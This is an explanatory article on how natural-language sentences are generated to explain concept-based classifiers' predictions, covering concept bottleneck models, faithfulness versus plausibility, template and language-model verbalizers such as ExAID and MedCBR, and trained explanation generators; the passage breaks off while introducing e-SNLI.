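# Generating Sentences That Explain a Classifier's Predictions from Its Concept Values

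## What are concept values, and what does a sentence add to them?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an X-ray, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Their earlier layers turn the input into features, a long list of numbers that training has made useful for the task. The last layer turns the features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Nobody chooses what each feature represents, and usually nobody can tell after training, so a birdwatcher can't use the features to understand why a photograph was classified as a red-headed woodpecker.

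Concept-based classifiers compute more interpretable intermediate values before predicting a label. A concept is a property of the input that a person can name and check, such as "red head" or "irregular border". A concept value is the number a model assigns to that concept for one input, either a probability or an activation (a raw network output with no fixed range). Some systems add a natural-language explanation, which is one or more free-text sentences offered as the reason for the prediction. The central question is whether these sentences describe the factors that produced the label or only give an account that a reader would accept.

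### The concept bottleneck model

The standard design comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, who revived an older idea from face and animal recognition. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) applies two functions in sequence. The first maps the input x to a vector c of concept values, and the second maps those values to the label y:

c = g(x),  y = f(c)

The function f never receives x, so the photograph can affect the label only through the concept values. Koh and colleagues contrast this with models that feed both the predicted concepts and the raw input to the final stage. In those models, the input can also affect the label without passing through the concepts, so changing a single concept's value does not isolate its effect.

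To build a CBM, one resizes one layer of an ordinary network to hold one neuron per concept, and adds a penalty whenever a neuron departs from the human label for its concept. Koh and colleagues did this for two tasks. For knee X-rays, the model predicted the severity of arthritis from 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For 11,788 bird photographs, it predicted one of 200 species from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The bottleneck caused little loss of accuracy. On the X-rays, the best versions had slightly lower error than a standard network, and on the birds, the best version misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for a standard network.

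The attribute labels in the bird experiment were noisy, so the researchers settled them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having black wings. A value trained on these labels is closer to "a kind of bird that has black wings" than to "black wings are visible here". A sentence can therefore report the value correctly but misdescribe the photograph, for example by pointing to wings that a branch hides.

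*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) distinguishes hard CBMs, which pass only zeros and ones to f, from soft CBMs, which pass probabilities. A sentence such as "The bird has a red head" expresses a hard value exactly, but a probability of 0.6 has to be rounded or hedged. Soft values can also carry information about the label beyond what the concept's name describes, a problem called leakage.

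People place a good deal of trust in a model whose concepts come from human annotators, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), but labelling every concept by hand takes an enormous amount of work. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) avoided hand labelling in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. They then removed concepts longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, concepts with no clear match in the training images, and concepts too close to a class name, since restating the class doesn't explain a prediction. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, these filters cut one list from 9,087 concepts to 4,380. In place of human labels they used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text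 matches an image, and trained each neuron so that its activation rises and falls with CLIP's match score for its concept.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses this recipe. It queries a language model class by class and filters the result, which leaves about 17 concepts per class on a 100-class image dataset. The weakness is that a model now names each value instead of a person. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, found "loud music" among the concepts of a label-free image classifier. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found that concept labels from vision-language models can differ considerably from expert annotations, and that a classifier can predict the right class from poor concepts. Any sentence built on the values has the same problem, because "red head" in the sentence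 means whatever the neuron labelled "red head" responds to.

### A worked example

In many CBMs, including the label-free ones and the bird model of Koh and colleagues, f is a single linear layer. The score of a class is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the concept values. Each term of that sum is a concept contribution, which Srivastava and colleagues define as the concept value times its weight for the class:

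contribution of concept i to class j = cᵢ × wⱼᵢ

Label-free CBMs first normalise the values so that each concept has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training images. A value of 2.0 means the image scores two standard deviations above average on that concept. Oikarinen and colleagues show a decision about a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, in which "a red head" contributed most and the lack of "a rosy breast" also raised the score. The numbers below follow that pattern but are invented.

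| Concept | Normalised value | Weight for "red-headed woodpecker" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| red head | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| black-and-white wings | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| rosy breast | −1.5 | −0.8 | 1.2 |

If these are the only concepts and the constant is zero, the class score is 4.1. In the last row, the weight is negative because a rosy breast is evidence for some other bird, and the value is negative because this bird's breast is less rosy than average. Their product is positive, so the absence of a rosy breast counts in favour of the woodpecker, and more than twice as much as the wings do.

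Here is a sentence that reports this: "The score for red-headed woodpecker came mainly from the red head; the absence of a rosy breast added half as much, and the black-and-white wings added a little."

This sentence reads better but misreports it: "This is a red-headed woodpecker because it has a bright red head and bold black-and-white wings, and it is clinging to a tree trunk."

The second sentence may describe the bird accurately, but it omits the second-largest factor and includes the smallest instead. It also mentions a tree trunk, for which f received no value.

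A sentence can mention every concept when there are only three, but the label-free bird model has 211, so a sentence has to select some and may omit others that affected the prediction. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species and ran the classifiers again. This changed 49.21% of the label-free model's predictions and 81.40% of those from LaBo, another classifier with concepts from a language model. It changed 0.12% of the predictions from their own model, which they had trained to use about five concepts per class. They chose weights for the whole class rather than by contribution to a single photograph, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a five-item explanation omits. Still, they are a reason to doubt that the leading concepts alone determine the label.

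### What words can express and a list cannot

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, say that free text is more expressive than explanations that only extract pieces of the input, especially when the reasoning depends on implicit knowledge. A sentence adds this expressive power to a list of concept values mostly through a few ordinary features of grammar, each of which lets a writer assert something the values do not support.

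A list of concept values may have an entry for "red head" and one for "white breast", but it has none for the relation "the red ends sharply where the white begins" unless somebody thought to include it. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that concept sets drawn from the images themselves miss relational and contextual concepts. A sentence adds the relation with a preposition, whether or not any value supports it. *ExCritique* (2026), which presents a visual interface for reviewing AI-generated explanations, gives an example. An explanation correctly named a cow and a sheep and got a perfect 1.000 on an automated score for naming concepts, although the presence of the two animals did not establish the relationship in question. It got 0.333 on a separate score for whether the image supports the explanation's claims.

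Negation is easy to get wrong in an explanation. The label-free CBM prints "NOT a rosy breast" when a value is negative. Srivastava and colleagues counted the top five reasons for each prediction on the bird dataset and found that 23.10% were of this kind, so a writer who mentions only what is present would omit nearly a quarter of that model's leading reasons. But "no rosy breast" is a stronger statement than the value −1.5 supports, which is strictly "less than the average image". The word "not" also doesn't show whether the absence counted for or against the prediction. If the weight had been +0.8, the same −1.5 would have contributed −1.2, and the missing breast colour would have counted against the woodpecker. Outside linear bottlenecks, it can be hard to tell whether the prediction relied on an absence at all. *What is Missing?* (2026) points out that counterfactual explanations, which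 change an image to see what changes the prediction, often swap one feature for another. It is then unclear whether the prediction relied on the presence of the first, the absence of the second, or both.

Readers often want to know why a classifier predicted one species rather than another, which the contributions to a single class cannot explain. Each concept's effect on the gap between the scores for classes A and B is its value times the difference between its two weights, cᵢ × (wₐᵢ − w_bᵢ), so a concept that adds 2.4 to both scores does not help distinguish them. In the ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues, "citrus fruit" contributes strongly to both "orange" and "lemon", while colours tell them apart. "An orange, because it is a citrus fruit" therefore names a large contribution but gives no reason to prefer orange to lemon. Words like "although" can also help by acknowledging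 evidence against the prediction. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) sorts the cues in language models' explanations into those that support the predicted label and those that contradict it. An explanation with only supporting cues can be accurate about each cue and still make a close decision look easy.

Words of degree cause a different confusion because they can describe either a concept value or its contribution. "A very red head" describes the concept value, here 2.0, whereas "the red head mattered a great deal" describes the contribution, here 2.4. The two can differ greatly, since a vivid feature with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. It is also unclear whether readers are better off with "strongly" than with a number. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) compared the two formats, though for scores of explanation quality rather than concept values. Verbal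 descriptions did about as well as numbers and sometimes slightly better, but for one of the scores, contrastiveness, they made users' decisions less accurate.

A sentence can also add the word "because", which can have an exact meaning in a linear bottleneck. If someone intervenes by setting the value of "red head" to zero, the woodpecker score falls by 2.4. Whether the label also changes depends on the runner-up's score. In one example, Oikarinen and colleagues' model wrongly labelled a photograph "poke bonnet", a type of hat. When they changed the value of "a hat" from 2.70 to zero, the prediction changed to the correct label, "strainer", so "because of the hat" was a fair explanation of the mistake.

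Readers can also take "because" as a claim about causes in the world. Koh and colleagues give the hypothetical case of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. A CBM can use swelling to predict the arthritis grade, so "severe arthritis because the knee is swollen" may describe the model's computation correctly but be wrong about the disease. A patient will probably read it as a statement about the disease.

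### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual terms for the difference between the two woodpecker sentences are plausibility and faithfulness, which come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, which for a classifier means how well it reports what actually produced the prediction. The sentence with the tree trunk is more plausible but less faithful.

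Jacovi and Goldberg use generated text as their example of plausibility without a guarantee of faithfulness. When a text generator learns from explanations that people wrote, its training rewards it for resembling them, and people write about birds, not about the weights of a particular network. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation and mistakes it for the actual basis of the prediction. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how a system that turns a network's internal activations into text could drift into a private code that a second network can decode but no human can read.

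Neither property is the same as truth about the input. Debole and colleagues describe a classifier that wrongly detects a necktie in a photograph and uses it to decide whether a celebrity is male or female. The explanation "Male, because of the necktie" is faithful to the model even though the photograph shows no necktie. An editor who corrected the sentence to match the photograph would make it less faithful and hide the error that a user needs to see.

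Nobody can therefore judge whether a sentence is faithful to the model by whether it sounds sensible. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also treat "interpretable by design" as a claim that needs testing, and the same should apply to CBMs. They think perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, because any explanation simplifies, so they ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree rather than as yes or no. That seems right for sentences in particular, since "a little" is a crude rendering of 0.5 but good enough for most purposes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

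A system can connect the sentence to the concepts and the label in three ways. A verbalizer, which is a template or a language model, can turn the finished concept values into an explanation. A text generator can write the explanation alongside the prediction, from the same features the classifier uses. Or the classifier can compute the label from the sentence itself.

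## How are finished concept values turned into sentences?

A verbalizer runs after the classifier has finished, so its output can't change the prediction. It receives the concept values and usually the predicted label. The simplest verbalizers fill in sentence templates using rules written by a programmer. Newer systems put the values into a prompt and use a language model to write the sentences.

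### Templates

*ExAID* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2022) is a template system for a neural network classifier that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevi, which are harmless moles. The classifier has no bottleneck, so *ExAID* has to recover concept values from a network that was not trained to produce them.

Lucieri and colleagues used concept activation vectors. For each concept that dermatologists look for, such as streaks or a blue-whitish veil, they collected images with and without it and trained a small linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two groups. The direction this classifier learns is the concept activation vector. A new image gets a high score for the concept if its activations lie far along that direction. They repeated the training 200 times per concept and averaged the directions.

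The program then rescales each concept's score and compares it with two thresholds from the training data to classify the concept as absent, moderate evidence or strong evidence. It also computes a directional derivative, which measures how the predicted class's score would change if the activations moved slightly along the concept's direction. If the class score would fall, the template lists the concept after the word "despite".

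The same rule applies to the woodpecker from the worked example. In a linear bottleneck, the derivative of a class score with respect to a concept is the concept's weight. If the thresholds are 0.5 for moderate evidence and 1.5 for strong, the red head (2.0) counts as strong evidence and the wings (1.0) as moderate. Both weights are positive, so the template prints "Red-headed woodpecker, because of strong evidence of a red head and moderate evidence of black-and-white wings."

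A reader can trace every word of that sentence to a number. But the rosy breast, at −1.5, counts as absent, so a template that lists only detected concepts leaves out the second-largest contribution. Simply printing the absent concepts too would make things worse. The weight for a rosy breast is negative, so the rule would produce "despite the absence of a rosy breast", which is the reverse of the truth. The rule looks at the sign of the weight, whereas the effect on the score depends on the sign of the value times the weight. A correct template needs both signs:

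| Concept value | Weight | Effect on the class score | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| above average | positive | raises it | "because of the red head" |
| below average | negative | raises it | "because the breast is less rosy than usual" |
| above average | negative | lowers it | "despite the rosy breast" |
| below average | positive | lowers it | "although the head is less red than usual" |

If the template also sorts the concepts by contribution, it can print: "Red-headed woodpecker, mainly because of the red head (59% of the score), then because the breast is less rosy than usual (29%), and slightly because of the black-and-white wings (12%)." This sentence is clumsy but describes all three concepts correctly.

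ExAID could not have produced the percentages, because Lucieri and colleagues had no meaningful way to scale the size of each concept's influence and used only its direction. ExAID's sentences can therefore describe a concept that barely affects the diagnosis in the same words as one that dominates it. The derivative also describes only the effect of small changes, so it doesn't show whether the diagnosis would stay the same if the concept were removed entirely.

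A template also carries any errors in the concept values into the sentence. Lucieri and colleagues measured how well their concept scores matched expert labels using the F1 score, which penalises both missed concepts and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect detector. On test images from the same collections as the training images, F1 ranged from 59 for regression structures to 79 for pigment networks. On two other image collections, it was between 50 and 57. The sentences had no other numerical evaluation. These scores measure how well a mention of "streaks" matches a dermatologist's label, but not whether streaks affected the diagnosis.

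The word "despite" was still useful. In one example, the network wrongly classified a lesion as a nevus, and the explanation listed streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a blue-whitish veil as evidence against that diagnosis, which gives a doctor good reason to re-examine the lesion.

Template sentences can also be written before the label and used to predict it. In *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust*, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2024) turned detected concepts into stock phrases, such as "the border is sharp and well-defined", and had a language model choose the diagnosis based on those phrases. They prompted the model to answer "without further explanations".

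### What a language model has to go on

Filling a template with 20 concepts produces a sentence that is hard to read, and a template cannot group related findings or explain a technical term. A language model can do both, but its only information about the classifier's prediction is what the prompt contains. If the prompt gives the label "red-headed woodpecker" and the three concept values without their weights, nothing in it shows that the breast mattered more than the wings. The language model will still put the concepts in some order, based on what it has learned about birds. It may also add the tree trunk, because descriptions of woodpeckers often mention one.

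MedCBR is the fullest recent example of this kind of verbalizer. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) present it in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*. They designed it to explain why a breast lesion on an ultrasound image or a mammogram is diagnosed as benign or malignant. A vision-language model first prepares the training data by writing a report on each image from the annotated concepts, the label and a clinical guideline. The researchers then train an image encoder to match images to their reports, predict the concepts and predict the diagnosis, all at the same time.

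For a new image, the encoder produces features h. One output layer, or head, computes the diagnosis y from those features, and another computes the concept probabilities c from the same features. A reasoning model R, which is a language model that works through a problem before it answers, then writes the explanation E from the diagnosis, the concept probabilities and the guideline G:

y = q(h),  c = g(h),  E = R(y, c, G)

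In a CBM, the second step computes the label from the concept values, y = f(c), whereas in MedCBR those values affect only the explanation. If someone lowers the probability of "spiculated margin", a spiky outline that suggests cancer, from 0.9 to 0.1, the reasoning model gets a different prompt and will probably write a different narrative, but the diagnosis doesn't change. "Malignant, because the margin is spiculated" therefore links two outputs that the classifier does not link. The two will often agree, since both heads use the same features, and the link may be medically sound. But the diagnosis head could be relying on a texture that no concept describes, and the narrative would read the same.

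### What the missing bottleneck buys

A bypass is a path from the input to the label that avoids the concept values. MedCBR has one because it makes the diagnoses more accurate. Harmanani and colleagues compared versions of the system with and without the bypass on two medical datasets and on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. The medical figures are AUROC, the percentage chance that the model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one.

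| Version | Ultrasound (AUROC) | Mammography (AUROC) | Birds (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder without concepts | 93.5 | 82.4 | 85.7 |
| True bottleneck | 91.8 | 81.8 | 67.0 |
| True bottleneck, with guideline reports | 92.0 | 83.1 | 72.9 |
| Separate heads | 93.6 | 83.2 | 82.3 |
| Separate heads, with guideline reports (MedCBR) | 94.2 | 84.0 | 86.1 |

The increases from 91.8 to 94.2 on ultrasound and from 67.0 to 86.1 on birds reflect two changes together, the bypass and the training reports. The two versions that both had the reports differ by 2.2 points on ultrasound, 0.9 on mammography and 13.2 on birds. This gap roughly measures how much useful information reaches the label without passing through the concept values, and no explanation built from those values can include that information. A bottleneck need not lose this much accuracy on birds, since the one Koh and colleagues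 built lost little.

### How the prompt shapes the narrative

The published MedCBR prompt starts with the predicted diagnosis. It then lists the concepts with a probability of at least 0.5, each with its percentage, and includes an instruction to write an explanation according to the guideline, "assuming the diagnosis is correct". The reasoning model receives neither the image nor a figure for how much each concept mattered. The diagnosis head could not supply that figure, because it assigns no weights to concepts. "90% confidence" in a spiculated margin means only that the margin is probably spiculated, not that it mattered a lot to the diagnosis.

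The prompt omits concepts that score below 0.5, so the reasoning model doesn't receive even a near-certain prediction that a margin is not spiculated. The shape of a mass on ultrasound is an exception. When "regular shape" scores below 0.5, the code prints "Irregular shape" but mistakenly keeps the score for a regular one. A mass with a 5% probability of a regular shape therefore appears in the prompt as irregular with 5% confidence, when the figure should be 95%. The language model can follow the prompt carefully and still describe strong evidence of an irregular shape as weak.

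The instruction to assume that the diagnosis is correct has a larger effect. For one mammogram of a benign lesion, the classifier predicted cancer and detected a regular shape, obscured margins and moderate density. The reasoning model wrote that a regular shape strongly favours a benign lesion, that obscured margins alone do not justify a diagnosis of cancer, and that moderate density alone is not suspicious. It then concluded that the margins and density together raised suspicion, and that the regular shape did not rule out cancer. The same three findings could have supported a benign prediction just as easily. The narrative explains how a doctor might defend the label, which was already fixed, but contains no information about how the classifier reached it.

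The reasoning model also reinterprets concept values that don't fit. For a photograph of an orange-crowned warbler, the classifier had detected orange on the upper tail. The field guide in the prompt mentions a faint orange crown, and the reasoning model suggested that the orange on the tail might be that crown. In a different bird example, it rejected the prediction because too many of the detected concepts conflicted with the field guide. Harmanani and colleagues count this ability to challenge the concept values as a strength, and it can warn a user that the values are bad. But the challenges come from comparing the values with the field guide, so they reveal little about what drove the prediction.

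### What the radiologist's rubric measured

A radiologist who did not know the true diagnoses scored the narratives for 20 randomly selected cases. The criteria were the share of concepts interpreted correctly, how coherently the narrative combined them, and whether it gave the right category of BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. On ultrasound, MedCBR scored 95.4%, 98.3% and 86.0%, respectively.

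For comparison, three off-the-shelf vision-language models received the image and the guideline but no concept predictions. Two of them scored even higher than MedCBR on this rubric, although their diagnoses were poor. On ultrasound, MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, scored 100%, 100% and 99% but detected 35% of the cancers. Qwen2.5VL-7B scored 100%, 100% and 98% but detected 30% of the cancers and called every benign lesion malignant. The third, Llama 3.2-11B, detected 33% of the cancers and scored no more than 17.5% on any part of the rubric.

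Harmanani and colleagues suspect that the high-scoring models mention whichever concepts make the explanation simplest, even if the image doesn't support them. That would explain the scores, because a model that can choose which concepts to mention never has to reconcile conflicting findings. MedCBR has to use its concept head's output, including any mistakes. A similar system that had the concept predictions but no guideline scored 86.3% for combining concepts and 73.0% for the BI-RADS category, 12 and 13 points below MedCBR.

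So the rubric rewards correct use of guideline logic, which is worth checking in a medical tool. But it does not measure whether the diagnosis depended on the concepts in the narrative. A system with a true bottleneck would get the same score as MedCBR if it wrote the same text.

### Reports from a true bottleneck

A verbalizer's explanations are better justified when the label actually depends on the concept values. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias*, built such a system, called MMCBM, to diagnose three types of tumour in the choroid, a layer at the back of the eye. Their dataset covers 750 patients and three kinds of imaging. GPT-4 extracted 103 concepts from the written reports of 97 patients, and two senior ophthalmologists checked them. One example is "late-stage leakage" of the dye that doctors inject before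 imaging.

Like ExAID, MMCBM uses concept activation vectors to score each image, but it makes the diagnosis with a linear classifier that receives only those scores. With all three kinds of imaging, it reached an F1 score of 91.0%, compared with 89.2% for a network without this bottleneck. A function keeps each of the classifier's weights between 0 and 1, so a detected concept never lowers the score of a diagnosis. It counts against one tumour type only by adding more to the score of another, so an accurate sentence about contrary evidence has to compare two diagnoses.

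The system selects the highest-ranking concepts and sends them to ChatGPT with details about the patient. ChatGPT then writes a report in the usual clinical format, which can include the diagnosis and treatment recommendations. The concepts in the prompt helped produce the diagnosis, so a report that used only those concepts could be faithful. But treatment recommendations come from ChatGPT's general knowledge of medicine, not from any concept value.

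The concepts can also be wrong about the eye. Among the ten highest-ranking concepts for each patient, only about 54% matched the ophthalmologists' annotations, so a report that listed all ten would on average include four or five findings the experts had not marked. The report might still describe the classifier accurately, as in Debole and colleagues' example, where the classifier detected a necktie that wasn't there.

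Wu and colleagues evaluated the concepts and the diagnoses, but not the wording of the ChatGPT reports. When six junior ophthalmologists could see the top concepts and adjust their scores, their average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 65.5%, while the average for two senior ophthalmologists stayed at 91.4%. This is good evidence that the list of concepts helps inexperienced doctors. The doctors didn't work with the reports, so the result doesn't show whether the reports help.

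### A contest between explanations

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) did evaluate the text itself. They studied neural networks that use a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict outcomes such as death in hospital. To find concepts inside a finished network, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first one's activations from a few entries in a learned dictionary. Each entry covers a few measurements over particular periods. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to name each entry from example patients. One name was "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (very low urine output).

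The same language model then wrote two explanations, each under 150 words, for the predicted risk of death. The first prompt contained the names and descriptions of the five concepts that a separate selector had ranked as most important for the prediction. The second contained 75 individual measurements with importance scores from a rival method. Another language model, GPT-4o, compared the two texts, in random order, on three criteria for 50 patients. Four experienced clinicians repeated the comparison for one of the rivals, Integrated Gradients, which scores each measurement by how strongly the prediction responds to it. The table shows wins for the concept-based text, then wins for the rival.

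| Criterion | GPT-4o | Majority of the clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Describes clinical concepts rather than single abnormalities | 33–15 (2 ties) | 39–4 (7 ties) |
| Helps a clinician decide what to do next | 32–18 (0 ties) | 23–9 (18 ties) |
| Faithfulness | 15–11 (24 ties) | 4–4 (42 ties) |

The concept-based texts did clearly better on the first two criteria and about the same on the third. "Faithfulness" here means only that a text accurately conveys the analysis in its prompt, so a text could be perfectly faithful even if that analysis were wrong about the network. Yeo and colleagues tested the analysis separately by removing or replacing the measurements it identified and observing how the prediction changed.

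The overall wins also don't show how much the clinicians disagreed. Their agreement was 0.04 on the first criterion, 0.18 on the second and −0.06 on faithfulness, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One clinician called 45 of the 50 faithfulness comparisons a tie, and another called none of them a tie.

Yeo and colleagues then tested how much of the advantage came from the concept names. When they removed the names and descriptions from the prompt, the 33–15 win on the first criterion shrank to 24–23. When they let the language model sort the rival's 75 measurements into concepts before writing the explanation, the rival won 39–11. The network and its predictions were the same throughout, so this criterion seems to measure mostly how well the material was summarised before the explanation was written.

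Another problem is that both prompts included the full table of the patient's measurements, with an instruction to explain only from the model's analysis. In one published example, the concept-based text lists five patterns behind a 64.6% risk of death: low temperature, kidney injury, mechanical ventilation, coma and a drug for irregular heartbeat. Its closing sentence adds "hemodynamic instability requiring vasopressors" (drugs that raise blood pressure), which is not among the five. The language model may have taken it from the table. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's "strong clinical priors can produce fluent explanations from any source", so a well-written explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model's analysis.

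### The verbalizer's own errors

A verbalizer can misreport concept values in several ways, even when the values are right and the label depends on them. The sentences below all describe the same woodpecker, whose red head contributes 2.4, its missing rosy breast 1.2 and its wings 0.5.

| Error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Because of the red head and the black-and-white wings." | The second-largest contribution is missing. |
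| Invention | "Because of the red head and the chisel-shaped bill." | No concept value describes the bill. |
| Wrong sign | "Despite the lack of a rosy breast." | The lack of a rosy breast raised the score. |
| Wrong order of importance | "Mainly because of the wings." | The wings contributed least. |
| Imported domain knowledge | "Because an all-red head sets this species apart from similar woodpeckers." | The classifier used a weight of 1.2, not this rule. |

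Every short explanation omits something, and how much this matters depends on the classifier. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a test in which a bird classifier kept only the five concepts that contributed most to each decision. Its accuracy stayed at 76.46%, the same as with all the concepts. A sentence that lists five concepts may therefore be nearly complete for such a model, although some individual predictions may have changed even though the accuracy didn't. Five concepts are probably too few for the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues, where keeping the five largest weights per species changed almost half the predictions. Thresholds that drop every absent concept, as in the MedCBR prompt, cause omissions that are easier to avoid.

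Invented details are mainly a risk with language models, since a template can mention only the concepts on its list. One remedy is to tie the verbalizer's choice of words to the concept values. A simpler precaution is to leave material such as the intensive-care table out of the prompt, so that the model cannot copy measurements from it.

Errors of sign and order often come from the prompt or the rule rather than the writing. A verbalizer has to guess both if it receives only the concept values and not their contributions to the label. A linear bottleneck already computes these contributions when it computes the label, so there is little reason to withhold them. MedCBR has no such contributions, and better prompting cannot supply them.

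Errors are also easier to find in templates than in a language model's output. A template makes the same mistake every time, so a programmer who reads the rule once can find "despite the absence of a rosy breast" and fix it for every future bird. A language model may get the sign right for one photograph and wrong for the next, so someone has to check each sentence against the numbers.

Imported knowledge is the hardest error to notice because the sentence can be true. It is sometimes intentional: Harmanani and colleagues put the guideline in the prompt so that doctors would learn why a spiculated margin is worrying. But joining the classifier's finding to the guideline's reason with "because" presents that reason as the classifier's own. A verbalizer can avoid this by stating the two separately: "The classifier detected a spiculated margin. According to the guideline, such margins suggest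 cancer."

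## How is a model trained to write an explanation beside its prediction?

A verbalizer's output can include only information from its prompt. A text generator can instead take as input the classifier's internal features, the same numbers that produce the label, and learn from examples to turn them into an explanation. In most systems of this kind, concepts appear only as words in the explanation, so there are no concept values to check it against.

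### Bird descriptions and a reward

The approach goes back to *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016). They started from a bird classifier that identified 84% of photographs correctly and extracted its features for each image. They fed these features and the predicted class into a recurrent decoder, a network that writes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a memory of the words so far. The training sentences came from a dataset with five human descriptions of each photograph, written to describe the birds rather than to explain a classification. The system added the explanatory part by printing "This is a western grebe because" before the generated text.

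Hendricks and colleagues wanted sentences that were both true of the photograph and specific to the species. "A large bird with a white neck and black back" fits a western grebe, but it also fits a Laysan albatross. The red eye tells them apart. The training loss has one term for each requirement. The first, the relevance loss, rewards the decoder for predicting the words that a person wrote about this image I of class C:

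L_R = −Σ log p(next word | previous words, I, C)

(The published formula lacks the minus sign, which is necessary if training is to minimise the loss.)

For the second term, the researchers trained a separate network to guess the species from a human sentence alone. It was right for 22% of new sentences, which is far above chance for 200 species. The decoder then writes a sentence s and earns a reward equal to the probability that this network gives to the correct class:

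R(s) = p(C | s)

The full loss is L_R − λ × (average reward), where λ sets the reward's weight. Picking a word is a discrete choice, so the gradient of the reward cannot pass back through it. Hendricks and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes each sampled sentence more likely in proportion to its reward.

The sentences did become more specific. The species-guessing network identified the right class from 59.13% of them, compared with 22.32% for a captioning model that had neither the class nor the reward. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the sentences of five systems for 91 photographs. The full system came first with a mean rank of 2.78, against 3.11 for the captioning model, a much smaller difference than in the network's results.

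Both terms allow the model to mention traits that the photograph doesn't show. Consider a young red-headed woodpecker, whose head is still brown. The reward formula doesn't include the image, so the words "red head" raise the reward whatever colour the head is. The relevance loss depends on the image, but the decoder also receives the class. Suppose nine in ten human descriptions of this species mention a red head. A decoder that doesn't use the image and always gives "red" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss on that word of −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. Using the image could reduce the loss by at most that much, and the reward would still favour "red" when the head is brown.

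Hendricks and colleagues saw this happen when they deliberately gave the decoder a wrong class label. The label influences the decoder's sentence but isn't affected by it. For a photograph of a cliff swallow labeled "painted bunting", the decoder wrote "a small bird with a red belly and a blue head".

The sentences are meant as "justifications", which describe how the visible evidence fits the network's output, rather than "introspection", which would describe how the network reached that output. The researchers chose justifications because non-experts may find them more useful.

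### Checking each phrase against the image

Two years later, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) dealt with the absent traits in *Grounding Visual Explanations*. Their system samples 100 candidate sentences from the 2016 generator and cuts each one into phrases such as "red beak". An existing localisation model then finds the image region that best matches each phrase and scores the match. These scores are hard to compare across phrases, because a correct "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct "yellow eye". The researchers therefore trained another network, the phrase-critic, to combine the phrases, regions and scores into a single score for the sentence.

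They trained the critic on pairs of sentences. One was a true description, and the other was the same description with an altered attribute, for example "black head" in place of "red head". The loss is zero only if the true sentence scores at least one point higher:

loss = max(0, score of altered sentence − score of true sentence + 1)

For a new photograph, the system discards clumsy candidates and keeps the remaining sentence with the highest score.

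Human annotators checked the results on 2,000 photographs. According to the paper's table, the share of sentences with no wrong phrase rose from 52.10% to 61.97% (the text gives slightly lower figures, 51.49% and 59.67%). More than a third still contained an error. In one case, a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the critic accepted "red beak".

A sentence that passes this check is more likely to be true of the bird, but the check gives no information about the classifier, because the critic doesn't use it. If two classifiers label a photograph "cardinal", one because of the red beak and the other because of the snowy background, the explanation "because it has a red beak" would pass for both. The check can also remove a faithful explanation, since a sentence that accurately reports a detection error, like the necktie in Debole and colleagues' example, would probably get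 a low score.

The system's answers to "why not another species?" have the same limit. The system picks a typical trait of the other species that the critic does not detect in the photograph. It writes, for instance, that a cardinal is not a scarlet tanager because the cardinal lacks black wings, without testing whether black wings would have changed the label.

### Learning from human explanations

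The bird descriptions were a substitute for explanations, which nobody had written yet. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected human-written explanations for a large text dataset. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" is paired with "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The label is "contradiction", and the human explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

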